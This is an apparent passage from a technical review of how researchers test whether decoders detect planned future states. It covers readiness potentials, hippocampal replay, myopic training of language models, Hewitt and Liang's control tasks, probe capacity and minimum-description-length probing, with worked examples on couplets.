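The present can also hold information about a coming movement before anyone has decided to move. For a second or so before a voluntary movement, the average voltage over the brain's motor areas builds up slowly. Many researchers took this "readiness potential" as a sign that the brain had already begun to prepare the movement. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*, showed that random noise could produce the same curve. In their model, a signal x changes at each small time step by

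Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here I is a weak constant push towards moving, k is the rate at which the signal leaks away, and cξ is random noise of strength c. The person moves when x crosses a threshold.

The signal mostly hovers around its average, m = I/k, and wanders up to the threshold by chance. If a researcher lines up many trials at the moment of crossing and averages backwards, the average s seconds earlier is roughly

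m + (θ − m)e^(−ks)

where θ is the threshold. With k at 2 per second, the average has covered 14% of the distance to the threshold one second before the movement, and 37% half a second before. The result is a smooth ramp, even though no single trial need contain one. It appears because the researcher has selected only the stretches of noise that ended in a crossing.

The control is to include stretches of signal that did not end in movement as well as those that did. The researcher takes every moment at which the signal reached a given height and counts how often a movement followed. In this model, the signal's height predicts movement and helps cause it, but the start of the ramp does not mark a decision. Once the current height is known, the signal's earlier path does not improve the prediction.

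Schurger and colleagues tested the idea by interrupting people with clicks at unpredictable times and asking them to press a button as soon as they heard one. The fastest presses came after a slow build-up in the signal that had started before the click. Nobody could have been preparing for the click, so those presses were probably fast because the signal happened to be near the threshold.

This model explains when people move, whereas the brain-scan decoders predicted which hand they would use. Two such signals, one for each hand, could extend the model to that choice. But with the leak used above, a chance advantage for one hand would almost disappear within 7 seconds, so noise could explain the scan results only if it fluctuated far more slowly.

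### Replay compared with past and coming choices

The same problem arises with paths in hippocampal replay. *The content of hippocampal "replay"* describes early studies that linked replay's content to where the animal had been, and later ones that linked it to where the animal would go. Past and future paths often coincide because rats return to places where they have been rewarded.

In *Hippocampal Replay Reflects Specific Past Experiences Rather Than a Plan for Subsequent Choice*, Gillespie and colleagues (2021) used a maze in which the rewarded location changed to separate the influence of past experience from that of the upcoming choice. The task encouraged replay just before a choice that depended on memory, and the researchers compared the content of that replay with past and future behaviour. The content was unrelated to the arm the rat chose next. The rats more often replayed places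 that had been rewarding earlier and places they had not visited recently. If the rewarded arm had stayed the same, replay of rewarding places would have looked like replay of the upcoming choice.

*Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* studied four rats that learned to avoid an arm where they received shocks. It also found no bias in replay towards the safe arm or the shock arm. Nearly all the replay took place at the main reward site between trials. One rat produced two replays just before entering the choice arms. Both ran up a shock arm, but the rat then chose the safe one, so a decoder that treated replay as a forecast would have been wrong both times.

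That rat might still have been deliberating, since an animal comparing two arms has reason to replay the one it rejects. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* reviews evidence that hippocampal activity regularly represents alternatives to what the animal does. So the lack of a link between replay and the next choice rules out the idea that replay simply represents the upcoming choice, but not the idea that it helped the animal choose.

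Evidence from people gives some support to both roles. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that replay of possible future paths before a choice was stronger when planning would be more useful. After feedback, when no choice was imminent, replay favoured paths people had visited less in the recent past, much as in Gillespie and colleagues' rats. The first result is harder to attribute to memory alone, because the strength of replay depended on how much planning would help.

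### Baselines for text

For a language model, the gain is always zero if X is the whole text so far, because the hidden state can't add information that the text doesn't already hold. The useful comparison is with what a simpler predictor can extract from the same text.

A unigram baseline, such as the 3% baseline in the couplet case, uses only how common each word is. An n-gram baseline predicts a token from the n − 1 tokens before it, using counts from a body of text. To predict a word eight tokens ahead, the researcher has to count pairs of tokens eight positions apart instead of neighbouring pairs.

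The baseline also has to use the right token. The probe reads the hidden state at the line break, but every couplet has the same line break, so counts based on that token do no better than the unigram baseline. A fair baseline has to use the last word of the first line, such as "storm". If a table of which line endings follow which, built from the training couplets, predicts 24% of the last words, the probe's advantage shrinks from 27 percentage points to 6.

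An input-only baseline is a separate decoder trained on the words of the whole first line, without the model's activations, so it can use the topic as well as the rhyme. If it matches the probe's 30%, the probe's score is no evidence that the model has computed anything about the ending. If it scores lower, the hidden state makes something easier to decode, but this could be general patterns of English, which the language model learned from far more text than the baseline's 1,000 couplets.

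*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) shows why the baseline matters. It measures the mutual information between a compressed summary of how a model processes the prompt and the tokens the model writes later. On text generated by a formal grammar, this information declined steadily for tokens further ahead. On a path-finding task it stayed comparatively high, which the paper interprets as planning for upcoming positions. But if the prompt names the destination, a summary that merely copied the name would also carry information about the end of the path.

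In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) label a case "can't say" and leave it out of their figures if the supposedly planned token already appears in the prompt. In one programming task, for example, a model's internal features pointed to the coming word "for" and suppressing them ruined the output, but "for" was also in the input. The rule is cautious, and it discards real plans along with false ones whenever the prompt states the goal.

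### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Even when a decoder beats these baselines, the information it uses may be in the hidden state for reasons unrelated to the future. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for why hidden states contain information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something now that helps only with later tokens. In the breadcrumbs account, the features that help most with the next token also happen to help with later ones.

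They separated the two by changing how models learn. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a penalty for giving low probability to the correct token. If θᵢ is the copy of the weights used at position i, and ℓⱼ is the loss at position j, ordinary training follows

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms with j greater than i reward a computation at one position for reducing the loss at a later one. Myopic training keeps only the terms with j = i. A myopic model can still read its earlier hidden states, but training never rewarded it for making them useful at later positions. The difference in loss between the myopic and the ordinary model, called the myopia gap, estimates how much pre-caching helps.

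Wu and colleagues first built a task that demands pre-caching. At each position the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and must output

yₙ = zₙ Σᵢ₌₁¹⁰ sin(10xₙ₋ᵢ) + (1 − zₙ)xₙ

The sine of the current number doesn't help with the current answer but may be needed at the next ten positions. A linear probe recovered it from the ordinary model's first layer. Because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) have almost no linear correlation, the probe could not have obtained it from the input alone. The ordinary models had losses between 0.003 and 0.096, while the myopic models had losses between 0.97 and 1.26, close to the 1.26 of a model that always outputs zero. The ordinary model cached the sine even when each later position had only a 1% chance of using it (p = 0.01), which left a 90% chance that none of them would.

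Ordinary English gave a different result. The researchers trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, on passages of 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Bigram version, which sees only the current token | 5.33 |

The myopic model achieved 94% of the ordinary model's improvement over the bigram version, though its training did not reward preparing for later tokens. In another test, a model that read the ordinary model's past states but worked only on predicting the next token reached a loss of 3.26. The ordinary model therefore loses very little accuracy on the next token by preparing for later ones. At this scale, a probe that finds future words in ordinary prose is probably detecting breadcrumbs, which are features computed for the current prediction that also help predict later tokens.

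The gap grew with size in the Pythia models, from 70 million parameters up to 2.8 billion. Wu and colleagues further trained models that had already had ordinary training, so part of the growth may be because pre-caching is harder for larger models to unlearn. The gap also depends on the task. When multiplying seven-digit by four-digit numbers, GPT-2 reached 96% accuracy with ordinary training and 60% with myopic training.

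Neither explanation corresponds exactly to planning. A model can cache a sine without choosing a future output. A plan that affects the words before its goal is useful immediately, so it can count as a breadcrumb. In an example from *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". It needs some representation of "accountant" to choose "an" over "a", and myopic training would reward that representation because it helps predict the next token. A small myopia gap therefore shows that a model gains little from preparing information it doesn't yet need, but it doesn't rule out this kind of planning.

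### When the present settles the future

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* also describes a network that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When the network outputs 4, a probe can correctly predict that it will output 10 three steps later, although the network needs no plan. A unigram baseline would predict these numbers poorly. A table pairing each number with the one three steps later would be perfect on numbers in its training data but fail on new ones, whereas a linear probe that had learned to add 6 would work on both. The probe would therefore far outperform the table on new numbers, even though the network only ever adds 2.

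The baseline must be able to add. It can then predict every later number from the current one, so H(F | X) is zero and the gain disappears. Zero gain is the correct result for this network, but the gain would also be zero for a network that had selected 10 in advance and counted up to it.

The main objection to this control is that conditioning on the present and past can remove the plans computed from them. Suppose a light on the left tells a rat to turn left, and the rat forms a plan and always obeys. The light predicts every turn, so the neurons add no predictive information, even if they carry the plan to the junction. A rat that alternates perfectly creates the same problem, because its last turn predicts its next. Soon and colleagues make the related point that some causal link must run from one of their volunteers' trials to the next, because choices do not arise from nothing.

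A positive gain is therefore evidence of information beyond the baseline, but a gain of zero does not show that there is no plan. The choice of variables in X also matters. The last turn happened before the current trial, so it can't be a result of the current plan, but posture can. A rat may lean left because it has already decided to turn left, so correcting for the lean removes part of the evidence for the decision. In the early study of splitter cells that Duvelle and colleagues discuss, the corrections for movement and position may have removed some real signals of the coming turn in this way.

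Experimenters can weaken the correlation between the present and the future by showing the light briefly, making the rat wait, and sometimes changing the rewarded arm during the wait. Trials on which the rat makes a mistake also help, as in Tang and colleagues' W-shaped maze, because the cue or memory that usually predicts the turn predicts the wrong one on those trials.

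## Control tasks and probe selectivity

A baseline measures how well a shortcut works, such as guessing the end of a couplet from the word "storm", but not whether the probe could have learned that shortcut from its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict random labels, which the probes had to learn themselves.

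### Random labels that recur

Their first task was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as "plural noun". The activations came from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, and the sentences came from a standard collection of English text with grammatical labels.

For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew one random tag C(v) for each word v in the vocabulary. Every occurrence of the word then carried that tag, whatever its role in the sentence:

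f_control(x₁, …, x_T) = C(x₁), …, C(x_T)

In the control task, "dog" might be tagged as an adverb throughout the collection. The random tags had the same frequencies as the real ones, so guessing the common tags would be about equally accurate in both tasks.

ELMo's activations cannot contain this random assignment of tags to words, because it did not exist when ELMo was trained. But they encode which word is present, and each word keeps its tag in the held-out sentences. A probe can therefore score well by identifying each word and applying the tag it learned in training. The best possible score is the share of words in the held-out sentences that also occur in the training sentences, plus correct guesses on the rest.

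Probe selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

The second task was to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. The answer is a position in the sentence, so a fixed random label would not work for sentences of different lengths. Instead, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word one of three rules: the answer is the word itself, the first word in the sentence or the last word.

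| Probe | Tags: real (%) | Tags: control (%) | Selectivity | Dependencies: real (%) | Dependencies: control (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (bilinear for dependencies) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(A bilinear probe scores each pair of words with a single weight matrix. The hidden layers add nonlinear steps, with 1,000 units in each.)

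All three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. The probes with hidden layers also score about 93% on the random tags, so their high accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Even the linear probe memorised many of the random tags. For dependencies, the probe with one hidden layer was slightly more accurate on the invented rules than on the real grammar.

Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the real task, but not that it did. For part-of-speech tags, the linear probe is equally accurate, which is some evidence that the information is in ELMo.

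Shrinking the one-layer probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 cut its accuracy on the control task from 92.8% to 80.6% and left its accuracy on the real task at 97.2%. Dropout, a popular precaution that switches off random inputs and units during training, did not help this probe. A dropout rate of 0.4 lowered its selectivity on tags from 4.5 to 4.1.

### Why shuffling the labels is a different test

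A researcher could instead shuffle the tags across individual occurrences, so that "dog" is an adverb in one sentence and a verb in the next. Remembering a word's tag from training then doesn't help, and even a probe with unlimited memory will score at chance on held-out sentences. This shuffle tests whether the activations have any relation to the labels. A couplet probe that had only memorised that "warm" follows "storm" would easily pass this test, because its activations do relate to the labels.

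The term "control task" now covers both procedures. Barez and colleagues recommend that every probing study report a control task, but define it only as giving random labels to inputs. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to judge from two countries' names whether they share a border. For the control, they randomly permuted the answers, and accuracy was 49% to 52%. Their selectivities of 0.30 to 0.37 are therefore about equal to the probes' accuracy minus the 50% expected from guessing.

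That leaves memorisation untested. If the random split was over pairs of countries, most countries appeared in both training and test pairs, and the probe could have learned which countries have many neighbours and which have none. A closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's control would keep the real map of borders but shuffle the country names on it.

A control task that gives each input a fixed random label is useful only if inputs recur. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual test a fixed random answer from A to D. A probe could predict these answers above chance on the test data only if the same question, or a close copy, also appeared in the training data.

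### Objections and replies

The control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. If word identity is easy to decode from the activations, even a modest probe will do well on the random labels, and selectivity will fall. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that the first layer's small advantage may come from word identity being easier to decode there.

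The same dependence can make selectivity misleading. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) probed two Pythia models for each word's depth in the sentence's structure and the length of its grammatical link. Selectivity was negative throughout training because random labels tied to words were easier to decode than properties that depend on the rest of the sentence. This does not mean that the models held no information about sentence structure. Selectivity did rise during training, and since control scores hardly changed, the rise reflected better decoding of the real properties.

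The same study also had the opposite problem. In some tasks, its control probe had to label words it had never seen, which is impossible with random labels. Selectivity was then higher than the real probe's score.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a conflict between selectivity and another test. They did not train a separate probe on GPT-2's activations. They trained a prefix, a set of 200 artificial tokens placed before the text, that made GPT-2 itself output the tag. They compared this with two ordinary probes:

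| Method | Real tags (%) | Control (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |

By this measure, prompting is the least selective of the three methods. But when Li and colleagues reset GPT-2's weights to random values, prompting scored only 13% on the real tags, barely better than always guessing the most common tag. The ordinary probes still reached 48% and 39%. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that prompting learns the least on its own. All three methods also did worse on the control task with random weights, which confirms that the control score depends on the model as well as the probe.

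Their defence of prompting is less convincing. The prefix works through GPT-2's own layers, so randomising those layers also severely limits what the prefix can learn. The test with random weights therefore can't show that the prefix learned little with the trained weights, which produced the 94%. With those trained weights, the prefix learned an arbitrary list of tags well enough to score 74%.

Another criticism is that control tasks are unlike language. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, but has only one tag in a control task. The ideal solution to a control task is therefore a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unknown words. The paper instead keeps the real labels and reduces the activations, for example to a vector that identifies only the word. The gain from the full activations is the information about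 the labels that this reduction loses, much like the gain over a baseline.

In practice the two approaches may not differ much. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that their errors are very similar in form if both use cross-entropy, which penalises a probe for giving low probability to the correct label. Hewitt and Liang used accuracy instead. In tests on English, French and Spanish, selectivity based on accuracy correlated only weakly with gain based on cross-entropy (0.09 to 0.16). But the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion correlated just as weakly (0.06 to 0.18), so the choice of score seems to matter about as much as the choice of criterion.

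Researchers can also prevent this kind of memorisation by training and testing the probe on separate sets of words. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count the letters in words, does this and argues that it makes a control task unnecessary. This is correct if recognising words is the only shortcut available to the probe.

### Choosing what the random labels follow

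A probe for a future state may rely on something other than the current word, such as the square a piece has just moved to in a board game, or a token's position in a longer text. For the board game, the control would label each destination square with a random future square and keep the same pairing in every game.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, built two controls for position in a study of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 reasoning tasks. Each model first wrote out its reasoning as a chain of thought. The researchers then copied the hidden state at each token of the chain into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" otherwise. On average, 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

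The probe had to predict this label from the hidden state. The label is the outcome of an intervention, not a future word, but the problem for the control is the same. States early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by decoding only the state's position in the chain.

The origin control assigns each position in the chain one random label, which is the same for every question. For example, all the 12th tokens might be labeled "recovering" and all the 13th "failed". The overall share of "recovering" labels stays close to the share in the real data. This is Hewitt and Liang's design with positions in place of words, and a probe can solve it only by identifying the position and memorizing its label.

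The within-position control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position in different chains. If 30% of the 12th tokens were labeled as recovering before the shuffle, 30% still are afterward, but those labels now belong to randomly chosen questions. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only how common each label is at each position.

The scores below are AUCs, averaged over the tasks, at one late layer of each model:

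| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity against within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the success rates of positions explain little of the real probes' performance. Selectivity against the within-position control was positive for all 50 combinations of model and task. Against the origin control, it was negative only for Qwen on a task about judging causes (−0.021), where the real probe was close to chance.

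The controls may be slightly too easy to beat. The researchers chose a regularisation setting, which limits the size of the weights, for the real probes and used the same setting for the control probes. The control probes might have scored higher with settings chosen for their own labels.

Neither control preserves differences between questions, which is a larger gap. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested each probe on questions it had not seen, so it could not have memorised them. But it could still learn what an easy question looks like and rate all of that question's states as likely to recover. Calculating the AUC separately within each question would show whether the probe can tell the states of a single chain apart. The data would allow this, because on average at least 96% of questions have both states that recover and states that do not.

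Some labels also change gradually over a sequence, and shuffling them token by token destroys this pattern. *Refit the Probe* (2026) instead moves each sequence's whole series of labels to another sequence, which preserves structure over time, as session permutation does. In its three tasks, control accuracy stayed at the level expected from position alone (about 50%, 24% and 18%), while the real probes reached 94% to 100%. This control doesn't test memorisation, because the series of labels assigned to a held-out sequence can't be learned from the training data.

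The same limitation can affect controls in studies of future states. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) asked Gemma-4-31B to choose between two branches of a small graph and probed its activations for a state on the branch it rejected. One control, meant to test memorisation, permuted the targets separately for each family of related graphs. All the test families were new, so memorising the training permutations could not help, and this control should score near chance whatever the probe's capacity. The study had no positive result for the control to test, because the real probe was right about both graphs in only 2.0% of 293 matched pairs, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used simple features of the text and the model's choice.

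### A control task for the couplet probe

A control for the couplet probe, which is right 30% of the time, should tie the random labels to the last word of the first line:

1. Pair each first-line ending at random with another that occurs about as often, such as "storm" with "night".
2. Give the couplets with "storm" the second-line endings from the couplets with "night", in random order, and the reverse.
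3. Retrain the probe, choosing its settings afresh, and score it on held-out couplets.
4. Repeat with new pairings and average the scores.

"Storm" can still lead to several different words, as it does in the real data, which answers the objection about "love". The overall frequency of each ending also stays the same.

In the earlier example, a table of which endings follow which predicted 24% of the last words. A probe that perfectly memorised the swapped pairs would also reach about 24%. If the actual probe reaches 20% on the swapped pairs, its selectivity is 10 percentage points, and memorised word pairs could account for most of its original score. If it reaches only 5%, the shortcut exists but the probe is bad at learning arbitrary pairs.

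Real pairs are easier to learn than arbitrary ones, however, because words that rhyme share their endings. If the hidden state contains the sound, a probe that has seen "form" followed by "warm" can use that pair to predict a rhyme for "storm". A second control should therefore swap whole rhyme families, so that every word rhyming with "storm" is paired with a word rhyming with "night". Suppose the probe scores 27% on this control. That can exceed the table's 24% because the sound also helps with first-line words missing from the training data. Only 3 points of the original 30% would then require information beyond the sound of the first line, and the topic of the couplet might supply it.

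Low selectivity would not rule out a plan. If a model always follows "storm" with "warm", a probe that decodes a planned "warm" will score the same as one that has memorized the pair.

The word-level control also requires words to recur across the training and test data. If most first lines in the test data end in a word the probe never saw in training, the control will score low however much the probe can memorise. The researcher should therefore report the highest possible control score alongside the actual one.

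Holding out words is also useful. If every couplet with "storm" is in the test data, the probe can't have memorised what follows "storm", so success would suggest that the hidden state contains something "storm" shares with other words. Holding out a whole rhyme family would go too far, because a linear probe can't learn its weights for "warm" if "warm" never appears as a label.

Ma and Rui compared probes at the line break with equally large probes at later tokens, but they did not run a control task with random labels. The probes at later tokens scored much lower, so probe size alone cannot explain the result. But the first line's last word may be easier to identify at the line break, just as words were easier to identify in ELMo's first layer. Running the control task at both positions would test this.

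### An equivalent for neural recordings

In *Probing artificial neural networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) compare how neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers use decoders. They cite the control-task results as a warning about overly powerful probes, but describe no control task on neural recordings. Neuroscientists more often use only linear decoders, reasoning that the next group of neurons could perform a similar readout. Ivanova and colleagues note that a linear decoder only approximates what those neurons could do, because the branches of real neurons can combine their inputs nonlinearly.

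A linear decoder can still memorise, as its 71% accuracy on the ELMo control task shows, although a decoder that reads only 40 neurons has far fewer weights. Whether this matters depends on the claim. Ivanova and colleagues see no reason to limit the decoder's power when a researcher only wants to predict a diagnosis from a brain scan. A claim that neural activity represents an upcoming turn needs stronger controls against memorisation.

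In animal experiments, a recurring condition, such as a cue, corresponds to a recurring word. Suppose a rat in the T-maze has learned 16 odours, eight meaning "go left" and eight meaning "go right". A decoder might predict the turn by identifying each odour and memorising its turn. For the control, the researcher randomly assigns "left" to eight odours and "right" to the other eight, then retrains the decoder on the same spikes. If the decoder predicts the real turns much better than the random labels, the activity groups the odours by the turn they signal.

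A control task that assigns labels to conditions at random needs many conditions. Sixteen odours can be divided evenly between two labels in 12,870 ways, but four odours can be divided in only six, and two of those are the real rule and the same rule with its labels swapped. With just a left cue and a right cue, those two are the only balanced assignments, so no control task of this kind is possible.

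Neuroscientists use a closely related analysis to measure shattering dimensionality. They train linear decoders on many or all of the balanced ways to divide the conditions into two groups, and average the accuracies. They take a high average as a sign that other neurons could read out many different distinctions from the neural code. But for someone testing a claim about one particular distinction, a high average is a reason for caution, because it suggests the decoder would have succeeded with almost any labels.

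The pseudosession test is also related to control tasks, but its invented labels have the same block structure as the real ones. It therefore measures how much a decoder can gain from drift rather than from recognising a cue.

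## Limits on what a probe can learn for itself

If a control task shows that a probe can memorise a lot, researchers can use a probe with lower capacity. A probe's capacity is how complicated a mapping it can learn, given its form, size and training data. Researchers disagree about whether to limit capacity, because a weak probe may miss information that is there.

### How much a linear probe can fit

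In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted the ways a linear decoder can split N points into two groups. For points in d dimensions, the number is

C(N, d) = 2 Σₖ₌₀ᵈ (N − 1 choose k)

The points must be in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on one line. Three points in general position in a plane can be labelled in eight ways, and a straight line can produce all eight. With four points, it can produce only 14 of the 16 labellings. If the four points form a square, the two missing labellings are those that give one pair of opposite corners one label and the other pair the other label.

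When N is at most d + 1, the formula gives 2ᴺ, the total number of possible labellings. A hidden state in Gemma-3-27B has 5,376 dimensions, and Ma and Rui trained their probes on 1,000 couplets. A linear probe could therefore fit any two-way labelling of those couplets, even one chosen by tossing a coin, because it has 5,377 adjustable numbers and only 1,000 conditions to satisfy. The share of labellings it can fit falls to one half only at 10,754 couplets.

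As with the T-maze decoder, only the score on held-out data is informative, and even that can include word pairs the probe memorised.

### What each limit restricts

Hewitt and Liang tried several ways of weakening their grammar probes. The table gives the probes' accuracy on the real labels and on the random labels of the control task.

| Limit | What it restricts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the weight matrix | How many directions in the activations the probe can use | Linear probe for word tags, rank 10: real 97.2% → 97.0%, control 71.2% → 64.0% |
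| Hidden width | How many nonlinear features the probe can compute | Two hidden layers, 1,000 → 10 units each: real tags 97.3% → 97.2%, control 93.2% → 81.7% |
| Weight decay, a penalty on large weights | How sharply the output can differ between similar activations | One hidden layer, grammatical dependencies: real 92.3% → 90.5%, control 93.0% → 84.3% |
| Number of training sentences | How many arbitrary pairings the probe sees | Cutting 39,832 sentences to 4,000 or 400 raised selectivity on tags but cost much accuracy on dependencies |
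| Number of training steps | How far the weights can move from their starting values | Little effect on tags; some gain in selectivity on dependencies for probes with hidden layers |

A rank limit doesn't restrict a linear probe with two labels, because the probe's choice between "left" and "right" depends only on the difference between two rows of weights, which is already a single direction. The same limit severely restricts a probe with one label per vocabulary word. At rank 10, Ma and Rui's probe for Gemma would have under 3 million weights instead of 1.4 billion.

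Shrinking the training set gives the probe fewer arbitrary pairs to memorise, but it also makes the remaining examples easier to fit, and the probe may generalise worse. The smaller set should hurt the probe less if it is learning a general rule than if it is memorising pairs.

None of these limits has an obviously correct setting. Hewitt and Liang found that each useful limit worked only within a narrow range. Their simplest probes also could not extract some of the information. After they tuned each probe with the control task, the best probe with hidden layers still identified dependencies more accurately than the bilinear probe (92.8% against 91.0%).

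### What a perfect probe would measure

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues against limiting capacity at all. Let S be the input text, R the activations and T the label. The argument has four premises:

1. The question "how much do the activations encode about the label?" asks for the mutual information I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R).
2. A probe's expected loss on new data is H(T|R) plus a penalty for the probe's own errors, which is never negative. The most accurate probabilities therefore give the best estimate, and weakening the probe only makes the estimate worse.
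3. The network computes R from S, and processing cannot add information about T. So I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S).
4. Different texts always produce different activations, so S could in principle be recovered from R. Recovery is also processing, so I(T;S) ≤ I(T;R).

Premises 3 and 4 together imply that the two quantities are equal. A perfect probe would measure how much the text reveals about the label. Its result would be the same for any network that keeps different texts distinct, even one with random weights, so it would provide no information about what the network had added.

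In the couplet case, a perfect probe could contain a complete copy of the language model. It would recover the first line from the hidden state, run the copy and report the last word the copy writes. If the model always writes its most probable next token, this probe would be right every time, even if the model never represented the rhyme word in advance.

The fourth premise is reasonable in theory, since there are far more possible vectors than texts if we ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic. In practice, recovering the text may be very hard, and the paper's own experiments show that real probes are far from perfect. The experiments compared BERT, a language model whose activations depend on the whole sentence, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. For each estimate, the researchers trained 50 probes and kept the best. BERT appeared to hold more information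 than fastText about parts of speech in five of 11 languages and less in the other six. In theory BERT cannot hold less, because its activations also identify the word, so the probes must have extracted the information less successfully from BERT in those six languages.

The third premise is harder to apply to brains. A rat's neurons encode memories and bodily states that no camera records, so a good decoder can find information in them about the rat's next turn that is missing from the experimenter's record of the present and past.

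### Measuring how easily information can be extracted

The usual reply is that probing measures how easily a simple decoder can extract the information. A network's later layers also have limited capacity, so they may be able to use a rhyme word that a single matrix multiplication can extract, but not one that takes a second language model to find. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* accepts that this is worth measuring but says that ease needs a proper definition. The number of layers in a probe is a poor measure of ease, since a single hidden layer can represent almost any function if it is wide enough.

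*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures, in bits, how easily a probe can learn labels from activations. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. The description length is the number of bits she needs to send him the labels. If the activations reveal the labels in a simple way, a short message is enough.

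In the online version of the method, Alice sends the labels in blocks. Before each new block, both of them train the same probe on all the labels sent so far, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block. With K possible labels and blocks ending at t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ₌₁^(S−1) log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

where pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. No probe exists for the first block, so each of its labels costs log₂ K bits.

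Suppose a researcher probes two layers of a language model for which of two rhymes will end each of 200 couplets. For simplicity, let the probe give the correct rhyme the same probability throughout a block:

| Couplets | Labels already sent | Layer A: probability | Layer A: bits | Layer B: probability | Layer B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 0 | 0.5 | 25.0 | 0.5 | 25.0 |
| 26–50 | 25 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 25.0 |
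| 51–100 | 50 | 0.9 | 7.6 | 0.6 | 36.8 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.9 | 15.2 | 0.9 | 15.2 |
| Total | | | 55.8 | | 102.0 |

Probes on the two layers reach the same final score, but the probe on layer A learns to predict the rhyme from far fewer examples. Encoding the labels with that probe takes little more than half as many bits as with the other. Without any probe, the labels would take 200 bits.

The variational version charges for the probe's weights directly:

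L = KL(β‖α) − E_β[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over the weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, β is the distribution after training, and the KL term measures in bits how far β has moved from α. Weights that must take precise values require more bits. The second term is the number of bits needed to send the labels, averaged over weights drawn from β.

Voita and Titov tested both versions on the control task for parts of speech. At ELMo's input layer, which represents each word without its context, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But its online description length was also greater for the random tags (302,000 bits) than for the real ones (173,000 bits), because the probe needed many examples to learn the random tags well.

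The variational method also removes unnecessary units from the probe. For activations from ELMo's first contextual layer, the probe started with 1,000 units in each of its two hidden layers. It kept 55 and 35 for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. Description length was also less sensitive than accuracy to arbitrary choices. At the input layer, accuracy was higher on the random task than on the real one in eight of 10 probe designs, while description length was shorter for the real task in all 10.

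This measure answers the objection about perfect probes because two networks can hold the same information but need messages of different lengths. It does not distinguish planning from other causes of easy decoding, such as a hidden state that clearly identifies "storm". The researcher should also calculate the length from a plain vector for the first line's last word. If the hidden state gives a much shorter message, the network has made the ending easier to extract, though it could have done so by combining the rhyme with the topic rather than by planning.

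### Comparison with an untrained network

Researchers can also find out what training contributed by probing a network with the same architecture but random weights. They give this network the same texts and train a new probe of the same design on its activations. In the couplet case, the labels should still be the endings the trained model wrote, because an untrained model writes nonsense.

Comparing a probe's score on a trained network with its score on a randomly initialised one removes the part that comes from the probe, the dataset and the architecture. Random layers pass on word identity and mix neighbouring words together, so a probe can learn a lot from them. Hewitt and Liang put a randomly initialised network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. A linear probe identified parts of speech from this network with 96.3% accuracy, within a percentage point of its scores on ELMo's trained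 layers. They report that Zhang and Bowman found similarly small gaps in 2018, and that the gaps widened when the probe had fewer training examples.

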